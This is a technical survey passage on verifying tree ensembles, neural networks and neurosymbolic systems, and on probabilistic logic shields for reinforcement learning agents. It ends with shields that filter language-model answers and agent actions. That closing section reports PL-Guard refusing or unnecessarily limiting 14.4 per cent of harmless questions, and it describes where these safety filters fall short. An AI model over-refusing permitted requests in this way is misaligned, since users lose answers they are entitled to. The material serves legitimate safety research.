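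### Compared with a plain neural network

A plain neural network has no variable called "red light". To find out whether it recognises red lights, a researcher has to use labelled images to search its internal activity for a pattern that appears along with them, then show that the network uses this pattern in its decisions. That last step is unnecessary in DeepProbLog or the Memory Reasoner, because the program computes the answer from the concept values. Anyone can change a value, run the rules again and see whether the answer changes.

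A network with built-in concepts still needs labels to check what those concepts mean. If the network has only shuffled the names, for instance by consistently reading 4 as 8 and 8 as 4, a few labelled images are enough to rename the concepts after training. Renaming cannot separate two different digits that the network reads as the same one.

The driving experiment suggests that concept labels matter more than logic for getting the concepts right. After training with concept labels, a model that combined its concepts in a weighted sum scored 62.1 on concepts and 70.8 on actions, while DeepProbLog with concept labels and the penalty for uneven use scored 61.7 and 68.3. DeepProbLog's advantage is that its actions always obey the written traffic rules, given the concepts. The weighted-sum model also used some extra concepts without names, which makes it harder to interpret than its concept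 score suggests. Marconato and colleagues did not compare either model with a plain network whose concepts were found after training, so the experiment doesn't measure how many labels the built-in concepts save.

A developer without concept labels can train several networks on the same task and compare the concepts they learn. If the networks fit the data equally well but disagree about a concept, the task has a shortcut. Agreement does not rule out a shortcut, because the networks may all have learned the same one.

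## Formal proofs about trained models: tree ensembles, neural networks and neurosymbolic systems

Labelled images show only whether a model's concepts are right for those images. A formal proof can cover other inputs too, but it needs a property that can be written in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. One example is that the decision stays the same if no pixel gets more than 1 per cent brighter or darker. "The network recognises red lights" cannot be written this way because nobody has a formula for what a red light looks like. Much of the work on proofs about trained models therefore concerns robustness. The Leuven work, by Devos, Davis and their colleague Wannes Meert, is about tree ensembles, which contain neither a neural network nor a logic program.

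Suppose a model $T$ grants a loan if its output is positive and refuses it if the output is negative. For a refused applicant $x$, let $B(x)$ be the box of allowed inputs, for instance all incomes within 100 euros of the applicant's and all debts within 40. The refusal is robust if

$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} T(\tilde{x}) < 0$$

Robustness verification is thus a maximisation problem. If the largest output in the box is negative, the model refuses every applicant in it.

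### Two trees and their boxes

For example, an ensemble of two trees with three leaves each might output an amount in euros per month by adding one leaf value from each tree.

| Leaf | Tree | Income | Debt payments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | below 2,350 | any | −2 |
| B | 1 | 2,350 or more | below 640 | +2 |
| C | 1 | 2,350 or more | 640 or more | −1 |
| D | 2 | below 2,320 | any | +1 |
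| E | 2 | 2,320 or more | 500 or more | −4 |
| F | 2 | 2,320 or more | below 500 | +3 |

The second tree lowers the score of some people with higher incomes. This can happen in gradient boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

An applicant with an income of 2,300 euros and debts of 650 ends up in leaves A and D, and the output is −1, a refusal. If income can change by up to 100 euros and debts by up to 40, the box covers incomes from 2,200 to 2,400 and debts from 610 to 690. Leaf F lies outside this box, so six pairs remain.

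| Pair | Where the leaves overlap | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | income below 2,320 | −1 |
| A and E | income from 2,320 to 2,350 | −6 |
| B and D | nowhere | |
| B and E | income of 2,350 or more, debts below 640 | −2 |
| C and D | nowhere | |
| C and E | income of 2,350 or more, debts of 640 or more | −5 |

The largest sum is −1, so the refusal stands throughout the box. Adding the best reachable leaf of each tree, B and D, would have given +3, which could not show whether the refusal holds because no applicant can be in both leaves. If the debts may change by 160 euros instead of 40, leaf F becomes reachable, and an applicant with an income of 2,360 and debts of 495 scores +5. This counterexample disproves robustness and also serves as a counterfactual explanation.

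Trees suit this kind of reasoning because each leaf is a box with a constant output. The output is also constant wherever a set of leaves overlaps, so a verifier never has to search inside that region. To test whether two boxes overlap, it only has to compare their end points, and if every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, they all share a common region.

The difficulty is the number of combinations of leaves. Ten trees with 64 leaves each have $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, as Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) note in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that the problem is NP-complete. It is this hard because trees can encode logic puzzles. Given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", one can build a small tree for each clause that outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's output can equal the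 number of clauses only if some input satisfies all of them, so a method that always found the maximum output quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

### From exact programs to bounds

Kantchelian and colleagues solved the problem exactly with mixed-integer programming, which maximises a sum under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. In this kind of encoding, each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 if it doesn't. Constraints ensure that the input reaches one leaf per tree and that the chosen leaves agree with one another. Allowing fractional variables makes the program much easier to solve but gives only an upper bound, since an input can then be half in one leaf and half in another.

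An upper bound is often enough, because if it is below zero, the true maximum is too. In 2019 Chen and colleagues computed such bounds from a graph with a point for each leaf and a line between any two leaves that overlap. A possible outcome of the ensemble is a clique, a set of points all connected to each other, with one point from each tree. Their method starts from the sum of each tree's highest leaf value, which is +3 in the loan example. It then merges trees in pairs, replacing each pair with a list of the leaf pairs that overlap. Merging the two loan trees lowers the bound to −1, the exact maximum.

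With a hundred trees, seven rounds of merging would give the exact maximum, but the lists grow so fast that in practice the method stalls after two or three. Most of its computation also goes to combinations that don't affect the bound.

### Veritas

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, present a search program called Veritas that avoids this waste. It picks leaves one tree at a time and always continues with the most promising partial choice $s$, which it scores as

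$$f(s) = \text{outputs of the leaves chosen so far} + \sum_{\text{remaining trees}} \text{highest output of a leaf that still overlaps}$$

In the loan example, choosing A leaves D as the best partner, with a score of −2 + 1 = −1. B can only go with E, which scores −2, and C with E scores −5. The score never underestimates what a partial choice can still reach, so after this single step Veritas can bound the maximum at −1. This proves the refusal without listing the six pairs.

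On a large ensemble the search may run out of time, but the best score among the unfinished choices is always an upper bound on the maximum output. For a lower bound, Veritas runs a variant that multiplies the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor $\epsilon$ below 1. This favours choices that are nearly complete, so the search soon reaches a real input, which may not be the best one. The factor also limits how far that input's output can be from the maximum. If $\epsilon$ is 0.8 and the output is 4, the true maximum is at most 4 / 0.8 = 5. A user who stops Veritas early therefore has a proof if the upper bound is below zero, a counterexample if the lower bound is above zero, and otherwise an interval that contains the true maximum.

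In the main robustness test, Devos and colleagues trained 50 trees of depth 5 on the MNIST digits and tested how much an image's pixel values had to change before the model classified it as a particular wrong digit. They ran 1,260 searches, each with ten bound calculations of at most ten seconds. Veritas gave a tighter upper bound than the clique method in every search. In 99 per cent of them, it also proved that its distance was exact by finding a misclassified image at that distance and proving that none exists closer.

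They then tested the methods on 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets (insurance claims, house prices, forest types and particle physics), using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths of 3 to 8. With 30 seconds per problem on a desktop computer, Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as the clique method. Where neither finished, Veritas's upper and lower bounds were much closer together. For three of the datasets, the gap was at most half the upper bound in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 11 per cent for the clique method.

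Veritas was more than 1,000 times faster than the clique method in 59 per cent of the calculations for the digits and in 15 to 25 per cent of those for the random problems. These figures measure how soon Veritas matched the best bound that the clique method ever reached, not how long an exact answer takes. The conference version, published a year later (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021), makes the milder claim that Veritas gives better approximations than the clique method while "still often being faster", and reports typical gains of an order of magnitude over exact methods.

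### Questions beyond robustness

Many other questions have the same mathematical form. Veritas can look for two inputs that meet some constraints and differ as much as possible in output:

$$\max_{x_1, x_2} \; T(x_2) - T(x_1)$$

If two applicants are constrained to differ only in sex, the maximum is the worst case of unequal treatment. An upper bound near zero proves that the model treats no such pair very differently, whereas an ordinary fairness test compares only people in the data.

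Their earlier system was built for this sort of flexibility and translated trees and questions into logical formulas for a general-purpose solver. It could check whether a model is monotone, meaning that raising one attribute never lowers the output, and determine which predictions are possible for a partly described person. It also accepted background knowledge, which helps exclude impossible cases. Without the rule that a football cross must end in the penalty box, for example, the solver can find an extreme prediction for a cross that ends elsewhere, which is useless for understanding real matches.

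Veritas also accepts such constraints. One model, with 100 trees of depth 10, predicted the number of views of a YouTube video from the words in its title and description. Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude. For a football model of 126 trees, it found a backwards pass from near the goal line, known as a cut-back, that raised the predicted chance of a goal. These results show how the models behave and are not evidence about actual videos or football.

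Verifying models with several classes requires another extension. A classifier of digit images must score the correct digit above the nine others everywhere in the box, but the 2020 experiment considered only one chosen alternative at a time. In *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) propose an approximate search for the multi-class problem, based on a more general verification task that also covers other questions.

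### Neural networks: cases, bounds and splits

Most of the neural networks that verifiers handle use the ReLU as their nonlinear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each neuron is therefore in one of two cases. Once a verifier fixes the case of every neuron, the network is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. But a network with 300 neurons can have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, and the problem is NP-hard, as it is for trees. Each combination is also harder to handle than a set of leaves. Its region has slanted sides, so even checking whether it contains any input requires solving a set of linear inequalities, and the output varies within the region.

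Modern verifiers avoid listing cases by passing bounds through the network. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two neurons, whose output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for $y$. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never active together, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for their shared input. A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line in $x$. On this range, the first is at most $(x+1)/2$ and the second at most $(1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds the lines, $x$ cancels and the bound is exactly 1.

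On real networks, even the bounds from these lines are loose. The verifier then splits the problem, for instance into $x \geq 0$ and $x < 0$, and computes new bounds for each half, where one neuron is certainly off. It drops a part as soon as the bound proves the property there and splits the others further. This is called branch and bound, and Veritas similarly drops partial choices whose scores are too low. Bound propagation uses the same matrix arithmetic as the network itself, so graphics processors can handle thousands of parts at once.

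Every year a competition tests these programs on shared problems and equally priced hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

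| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | Safety rules for the advice given | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Drone controller, 6 inputs | 275 | Stability | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Sentence classifier, 30 inputs | 4,000 | Reworded sentences keep their class | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Photo classifier, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness | 127 | 33 | 200 |
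| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | Robustness, from one pixel to all | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The first verification of the collision-avoidance networks' properties took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs each solved all 186 problems, taking at most two minutes per problem.

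The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is huge, but its 18 problems include changes to a single pixel, which barely affect most of the network. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. But they use attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and so makes bounds looser. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the winner's figure of 123 is safer. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, and the transformer set would hardly expose false proofs, because its designers had removed nearly all the problems with a known counterexample. The designers had also removed the easiest problems, so the winner's figure is lower than it would be on a random sample.

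Provable robustness also comes with lower accuracy. The best network that the organisers of one problem set could train for small photographs classified 85 per cent of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that only 60 per cent were both classified correctly and robust when every pixel could change by 2 of 255 brightness steps. When pixels could change by 8 steps, accuracy dropped to 58 per cent and the provable share to about 35 per cent. Developers had trained all these networks specifically to make proofs easier.

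A robustness proof for one photograph also doesn't cover the next, because the box surrounds only the first image. Proofs about whole regions of possible situations, as for the aircraft networks, are mostly limited to networks with few inputs. The proof for the sentence classifier covers only a small network, whose input is the numbers that a much larger language model, Sentence-BERT, produces from each sentence.

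A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. One entrant, NeuralSAT, settled more than 2,600 problems but gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave no such answers, although its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. Nobody independently checks the "proved" answers yet. The organisers eventually want to require each program to output a proof that others can check.

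### Passing bounds through the logic

A DeepProbLog-style system is a neural network followed by a circuit of additions and multiplications, so the same tools can in principle handle both parts. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) attach the compiled circuit to the network, export the result as a single graph in a standard file format, and run an ordinary bound-propagation program on it. They work at the Greek research centre Demokritos and at Imperial College London, and none lists a Leuven affiliation, but their subject matter is linked to Leuven. They name DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog among the systems they have in mind and use DeepProbLog's digit addition as a test.

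Their main example is a car with two networks. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules say that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it either brakes or accelerates. The circuit computes the probability that the networks' outputs satisfy these rules:

$$P = (1 - p_{\text{red}})(1 - p_{\text{car}})\, p_{\text{accelerate}} + p_{\text{brake}}$$

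Suppose that, for all allowed changes to the image, the network's outputs stay within these ranges: red light 0.5 to 0.7, car in front 0.7 to 0.9, accelerate 0.2 to 0.4 and brake 0.6 to 0.8. The lowest value of each term gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.606. This is above 0.5, the threshold that Manginas and colleagues use, so the property holds. Because this calculation treats the outputs separately, its result is slightly below the exact minimum of 0.612. The brake and accelerate outputs must add up to 1, so they cannot both be at their lowest.

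Finding the exact range takes a lot of computation. The minimum and maximum of such a formula always occur where each input is at one end of its range, but $n$ inputs give $2^n$ such corners. Manginas and colleagues prove that exact bounding is even harder when starting from the uncompiled rules, because evaluating each corner is then #P-hard. Once the rules have been compiled into a circuit, the problem is still NP-hard for each image.

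They measured the effect of the approximation on sums of two to six handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of test sums for which each method proved that a pixel change of 0.001 cannot change the answer. Both methods use interval bounds for the network and differ only in how they treat the circuit.

| Digits in the sum | Interval bounds through the circuit | Exact solver for the circuit |
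|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60 | 90.60 |
| 3 | 86.11 | 86.17 |
| 4 | 81.21 | 81.33 |
| 5 | 76.67 | 78.31 |

The approximation loses almost nothing until the fifth digit. The exact solver did not finish any five-digit problem within 72 hours when the pixel change was 0.01. Marabou, an established exact verifier for neural networks, took 314 seconds per image for the digit network without any logic.

These percentages fall as digits are added because every image must be provably stable. If each image is provably stable 95.2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, five images are all stable 78 per cent of the time, which matches the exact solver's result. The network that reads the digits is the main limit on the proof, since the addition rule adds hardly any difficulty.

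The driving test leads to the same conclusion. It used 3,143 dashcam frames and two six-layer networks, and a proof took about 0.09 seconds per frame. The method proved the rules robust for 96.8 per cent of test frames at a pixel change of 0.00001, 82.6 per cent at 0.0001, 6.2 per cent at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The competition tests networks against changes of one to eight of these steps. Part of the gap is avoidable, because Manginas and colleagues used plain intervals, the loosest kind of bound, on networks not trained for verification. They suggest trying line bounds and such training next.

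$P$ also measures only whether the networks' outputs agree with the rules, not whether those outputs are correct. If both networks miss a red light on an empty road with full certainty, $P$ is 1, and a robustness proof would show that the error persists under small changes to the input.

### How far proofs reach for each kind of model

Verification is most complete for tree ensembles. Veritas usually finds the exact robustness distance for a few dozen shallow trees and still gives bounds for several hundred, and it can be used for questions ranging from robustness to fairness. Neural network verifiers can handle models with millions of parameters, but at that size they prove little beyond the stability of the prediction for a single image under small changes. For networks with a handful of inputs, they can also prove safety rules and the stability of a controller. For probabilistic neurosymbolic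 systems, the evidence so far is limited to the robustness of small image networks, under pixel changes mostly too small for a camera to record.

This gives little support to the claim that a symbolic component makes a system easier to verify. Attaching a circuit adds a stage to verify, and the network before it remains just as hard to verify. The trees are better evidence for a weaker version of the claim, since their explicit thresholds make overlap easy to check. But none of these studies compares trees and networks of equal accuracy on the same property.

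A written rule helps by dividing the work, as it did in DeepProbLog's sorting program. If a network's reading of each of five digit images is provably stable, so is the sum of those readings. A plain network that takes all five images at once has 3,920 inputs instead of 784, and its verifier has to handle them together.

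## Experiments in simulated environments: probabilistic logic shields

A shield checks what a system does as it runs, whereas a verifier examines a finished model. Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, its policy assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent takes one and receives a reward. Training raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards. A car learning to drive this way would have to crash many times to learn to avoid crashes. A shield applies a written safety specification from the first step of training, so the agent can avoid dangers it hasn't met yet.

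### Shields that reject actions

The usual shield filters the agent's actions. If the agent proposes an action that breaks the specification, the shield rejects it and the agent has to propose another. These shields often build on formal verification and can give strong guarantees. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023, with De Raedt as last author) describes two weaknesses of these shields.

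A rejecting shield requires yes-or-no facts, but sensors give probabilities. Suppose an agent's sensors report fire above it with probability 0.6, to the right with 0.4, and below and to the left with 0.1 each. The shield has to round these numbers, so it treats the fire above as certain and the fire on the right as absent. The agent may then move right despite the 0.4 probability of fire there.

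Training with a rejecting shield can also miss the best policy, even if the safety facts are perfect, because it updates the network's policy using actions taken by the shielded policy. Suppose a car's network gives accelerating a probability of 0.9 and braking 0.1, and the shield rejects accelerating. The car brakes every time, but the training program updates the network as if it had chosen braking with probability 0.1. If braking leads to a poor reward, training makes braking less probable and accelerating more probable, although the car has never accelerated.

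### Weighting each action by its safety

A probabilistic logic shield changes the probabilities of the actions and doesn't reject any that have some chance of being safe. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent's network gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and let $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$ be the probability, according to a ProbLog program, that the action is safe. The shielded policy is

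$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s), \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The denominator is the average safety of the agent's choices, so actions safer than average become more probable and less safe ones become less probable.

In the paper's driving example, a neural network reads the sensors and reports an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8. The rules say that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9 and that the car is safe if it doesn't crash:

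```
0.8::obstc(front).
0.9::crash :- obstc(front), act(accel).
safe :- \+crash.
```

Accelerating causes a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it is safe with probability 0.28. The sensors also give a probability of 0.2 for an obstacle on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that turning towards an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking and doing nothing are always safe.

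| Action | Network's probability | Probability that it is safe | Product | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The products add up to 0.52, the probability that the original policy acts safely. Shielding raises this probability to 0.68, but accelerating is still the most probable action. A rejecting shield that treated the probable obstacle ahead as certain would never accelerate here, so the probabilistic shield can be less cautious than a rejecting one in a single decision.

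The proof that the shielded policy is at least as safe takes two lines. Write $p_a$ for the safety of action $a$. Then

$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}) = \sum_a \pi^+(a)\, p_a = \frac{\sum_a \pi(a)\, p_a^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\, p_a} \;\geq\; \frac{\big(\sum_a \pi(a)\, p_a\big)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\, p_a} = P_\pi(\text{safe})$$

The inequality holds because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The difference between the two is the variance, so the gain in safety equals the variance of the actions' safety divided by their average safety. If all actions are equally safe, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing. If all actions are certain to be unsafe, the average is zero and the formula is undefined.

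### What the proof guarantees

The theorem guarantees that, in any one state, the shielded policy is at least as likely to take a safe action as the network's own policy, when the ProbLog program computes both probabilities from the same sensor readings. It sets no minimum level of safety, so a policy whose probability of a safe action rises from 0.01 to 0.02 satisfies it. It also covers only one decision at a time, and a safe action now can lead to a state in which every option is unsafe.

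The theorem also does not guarantee safety in the world outside the program. Suppose the front sensor in the example is wrong and the road ahead is actually clear, with cars on both sides. Without the shield, the car turns and crashes with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The shield makes the car less likely to accelerate, which would be harmless here, and raises the chance of a crash to about 0.35. The theorem still holds, because the program's estimate of safety has gone up. An error in the rules has the same effect as an error in the sensors.

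The comparison is also with the network inside the shield, not with a network trained without one. Yang and colleagues point out that the two would probably differ, because the inner network learns to do well with the shield correcting it. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether shielded training leads to fewer accidents than unshielded training.

### Training through the shield

ProbLog programs compile into circuits that supply gradients, so the training program can treat the shield as the last layer of the policy. It updates the network according to

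$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^+(a_t \mid s_t) + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\Psi_t$ measures how good the outcome was. (Yang and colleagues print the safety term with a minus sign, as the gradient of a loss. A program that climbs towards higher reward has to add it.)

The reward term uses the shielded policy, which chose the action, so the mismatch from rejecting shields disappears. In the braking example, the shielded probability of braking is already 1, so a poor reward no longer pushes the network towards accelerating. But an uncertain shield still lets some unsafe actions through, and the reward term encourages those that earn high rewards. The safety term counteracts this, and the designer sets its strength through $\alpha$. The network also learns from this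 term about actions it didn't take, since the program computes the safety of all actions.

Yang and colleagues state that this training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state. They have no such result for noisy sensors.

### Stars, ghosts and a race track

The researchers tested the method in three simulated environments, each in two versions. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid without walking into fires. In Pacman, moving ghosts replace the fires. In Car Racing, the agent steers a car round a track while staying off the grass. One agent had no shield and learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second had a rejecting shield called VSRL, and a third had the probabilistic shield. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and they repeated each run with five random seeds.

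The shielded agents used the same safety rules and sensors. The sensors were small neural networks with more than 99 per cent accuracy on 100 validation images. The table gives the total number of violations during training, rescaled for each environment, and lower is better.

| Environment | No shield | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable actions | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
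| Stars, random actions | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that the probabilistic shield had 51.3 per cent fewer violations than the unshielded agent and 24.5 per cent fewer than the rejecting shield, with rewards 4.5 and 6.5 per cent higher. In their table, violations average 0.78 for the unshielded agent, 0.55 for the rejecting shield and 0.33 for the probabilistic shield. These averages would mean reductions of about 58 and 41 per cent, so the reported reductions must have been calculated some other way. Both sets of figures show the fewest violations with the probabilistic shield.

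The probabilistic shield's advantage over the rejecting shield varies a lot. Where the fires stand still and actions always work, rejection is enough. In Car Racing, the rejecting shield did worse than no shield on the smoother track, and with perfect sensors it led to 18 per cent more violations than no shield across both tracks. The shield's sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed, so an action that passes the check can still put the car on the grass. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent in this position has to act a little unsafely to learn, which the probabilistic shield allows.

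Sensor noise explains less of the result than the paper suggests. With perfect sensors, the probabilistic shield still had 25.7 per cent fewer violations than the rejecting one, about the same margin as with noisy sensors. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the better training method, though the noisy sensors were still right 99 per cent of the time, which is not a hard test of handling noise.

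Results also depended on $\alpha$ and were best when it was between 0.1 and 1. At 5, the agent in the easier Stars environment collected less than a quarter of the reward it got at 1, and its violations rose from 0.01 to 0.50. For each environment, the researchers chose the $\alpha$ that gave the fewest violations in these same runs. This gives their method a small advantage over the plain rejecting shield, which had nothing to tune.

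### The cost of looking ahead

A shield that checks one step can't stop an agent from walking into a corner where a ghost will trap it. The program can include later steps, but it then needs more sensors and a larger circuit. Yang and colleagues measured the cost in Pacman:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compiling (seconds) | Evaluating (seconds) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
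| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | no figure |

Most of the benefit comes with the second step. The fourth makes the circuit 45 times larger, and evaluating it takes 27 seconds, which is too slow for training an agent over hundreds of thousands of steps. The program also has to describe how the ghosts move, and a designer often won't know how the environment will change.

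### Learning the safety of whole manoeuvres

A newer method from Leuven provides long-range safety without a larger circuit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the shield to options, which are manoeuvres made of many actions, such as "drive to the next crossing on the left". Each option has its own policy for choosing actions and a rule for when it ends. An option is safe if every step is safe, so the risk accumulates. Ten steps that are each safe with probability 0.95 make an option that is safe with probability 0.60.

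Calculating this number directly would need a model of the environment. Ascari and colleagues learn it from experience, using the fact that an option's safety now depends on its safety one step later:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1 - \beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s', o)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\beta(s')$ is the probability that option $o$ ends there. The safety critic stores an estimate for each state and option and corrects it after every step. Suppose the estimate for the current state is 0.5, the step just taken was safe with probability 0.9, the option continues, and the estimate for the next state is 0.8. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and if the critic moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards this value, the estimate becomes 0.522. The agent then uses these estimates to reweight its options with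 the same formula as before. A small ProbLog program computes the one-step probabilities and only has to reason one cell ahead.

Ascari and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution if no option lasts longer than some fixed number of steps, and that applying it repeatedly reaches that solution. The proof uses the environment's true probabilities and does not bound the error of a critic that learns from samples. If a critic overrates an option, the agent chooses it more often.

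Their experiments use LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. On the large map, the agent has to take a long detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians on the shortest route. The agent has four options, one for driving to the next crossing in each direction. The researchers wrote these options themselves and assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise.

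| Agent on the large map | Reached the goal reliably | Violations with the option shield, critic learning during training |
|---|---|---|
| Options without any safety mechanism | yes | 87 per cent fewer |
| Options with an automatically adjusted penalty for violations | yes | 83 per cent fewer |
| Single actions with the one-step probabilistic shield | no | no useful comparison |

These figures are averages over ten seeds and half a million steps. In the tuning runs, the agent with the adjusted penalty committed about 770 violations, so an 83 per cent reduction would still leave roughly 130. A critic trained beforehand brought violations close to zero, but collecting the experience it learns from could itself be dangerous outside a simulator.

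The smaller map is a better test of looking ahead because the simulated car repeats its previous action with probability 0.3, whatever the agent chooses, so braking next to a pedestrian may come too late. Agents with either kind of shield learned to reach the goal. The option shield had 75 per cent fewer violations than the one-step shield while its critic was still learning, and 98 per cent fewer with a critic trained beforehand.

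The sensors in these experiments are also noise-free, so every one-step probability is 0 or 1. The only uncertainty is about where the car will end up, so the method has not been tested with unreliable perception, which was the original reason for using probabilities.

### Several agents at once

In Amsterdam, Chatterji and Acar (2024) tested the one-step shield on groups of agents in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They give each agent its own shield and use "safe" to mean any behaviour the designer wants. In the game of Stag Hunt, two players each earn a lot if both hunt the stag, earn a little if they hunt hares, and lose if they hunt the stag alone. Unshielded agents settled on hares and earned 2 per round. Agents with a shield against hunting hares earned 5, as expected, since the shield left them only one move. A subtler shield steered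 agents towards a 60/40 mixture of the two moves, which is also an equilibrium of the game but which unshielded agents never found. These agents earned about 2.6, as theory predicts.

In a grid version of the game, much depended on how the rules were worded. Under the weak shield, agents were meant to cooperate only when both were near a stag. Under the strong shield, they were meant to cooperate wherever they were.

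| Shield | Stags caught per episode | Reward in training | Average safety according to the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 14 | not measured |
| Weak | 12.8 | 68 | 0.96 |
| Strong | 77.3 | 387 | 0.95 |

The two shields have nearly the same safety scores but very different results. Each score measures agreement with that shield's own rules, so it can't show which set of rules is better.

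In groups of five agents that shared network weights, shielding some agents also made the others cooperate more. This happened even in a public goods game where contributions returned less than the agents put in, so the group earned less. Chatterji and Acar prove that shielding makes the group's joint policy at least as safe as before in expectation, but they state that this doesn't hold at each step. They list the amount of computation and the reliance on hand-written rules as the main limits.

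### Shields for language models

In 2025 and 2026 several groups built shields for language models, mostly for agents that use tools such as a web browser or a file system. None of these shields reweights a model's actions with a ProbLog program as the Leuven shield does, but some are similar.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in method to these shields, but it filters a language model's answers. A language model assesses whether statements such as "the user request is harmful" are true of a question and its draft answer. Its probabilities for the words "True" and "False" go into a ProbLog program, whose rules determine whether to recommend keeping the draft, rewriting it or refusing. In a test on 200 unsafe and 250 harmless questions, this reduced harmful answers from 44 to 1 (22.0 to 0.5 per cent), while a language model acting as judge reduced them to 6.0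 per cent. But the ProbLog version refused or unnecessarily limited its answers to 14.4 per cent of the harmless questions, compared with 5.2 per cent for the judge. Another language model scored the results. The theorem about shielded policies doesn't apply here, because the original model writes the final answer and doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

For agents that browse the web, *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents and combines them in circuits with learned weights. The system found 90.1 per cent of rule violations and raised false alarms in 4.8 per cent of cases. It sets every fact to true or false before the circuit runs, so it has the same rounding problem as a rejecting shield.

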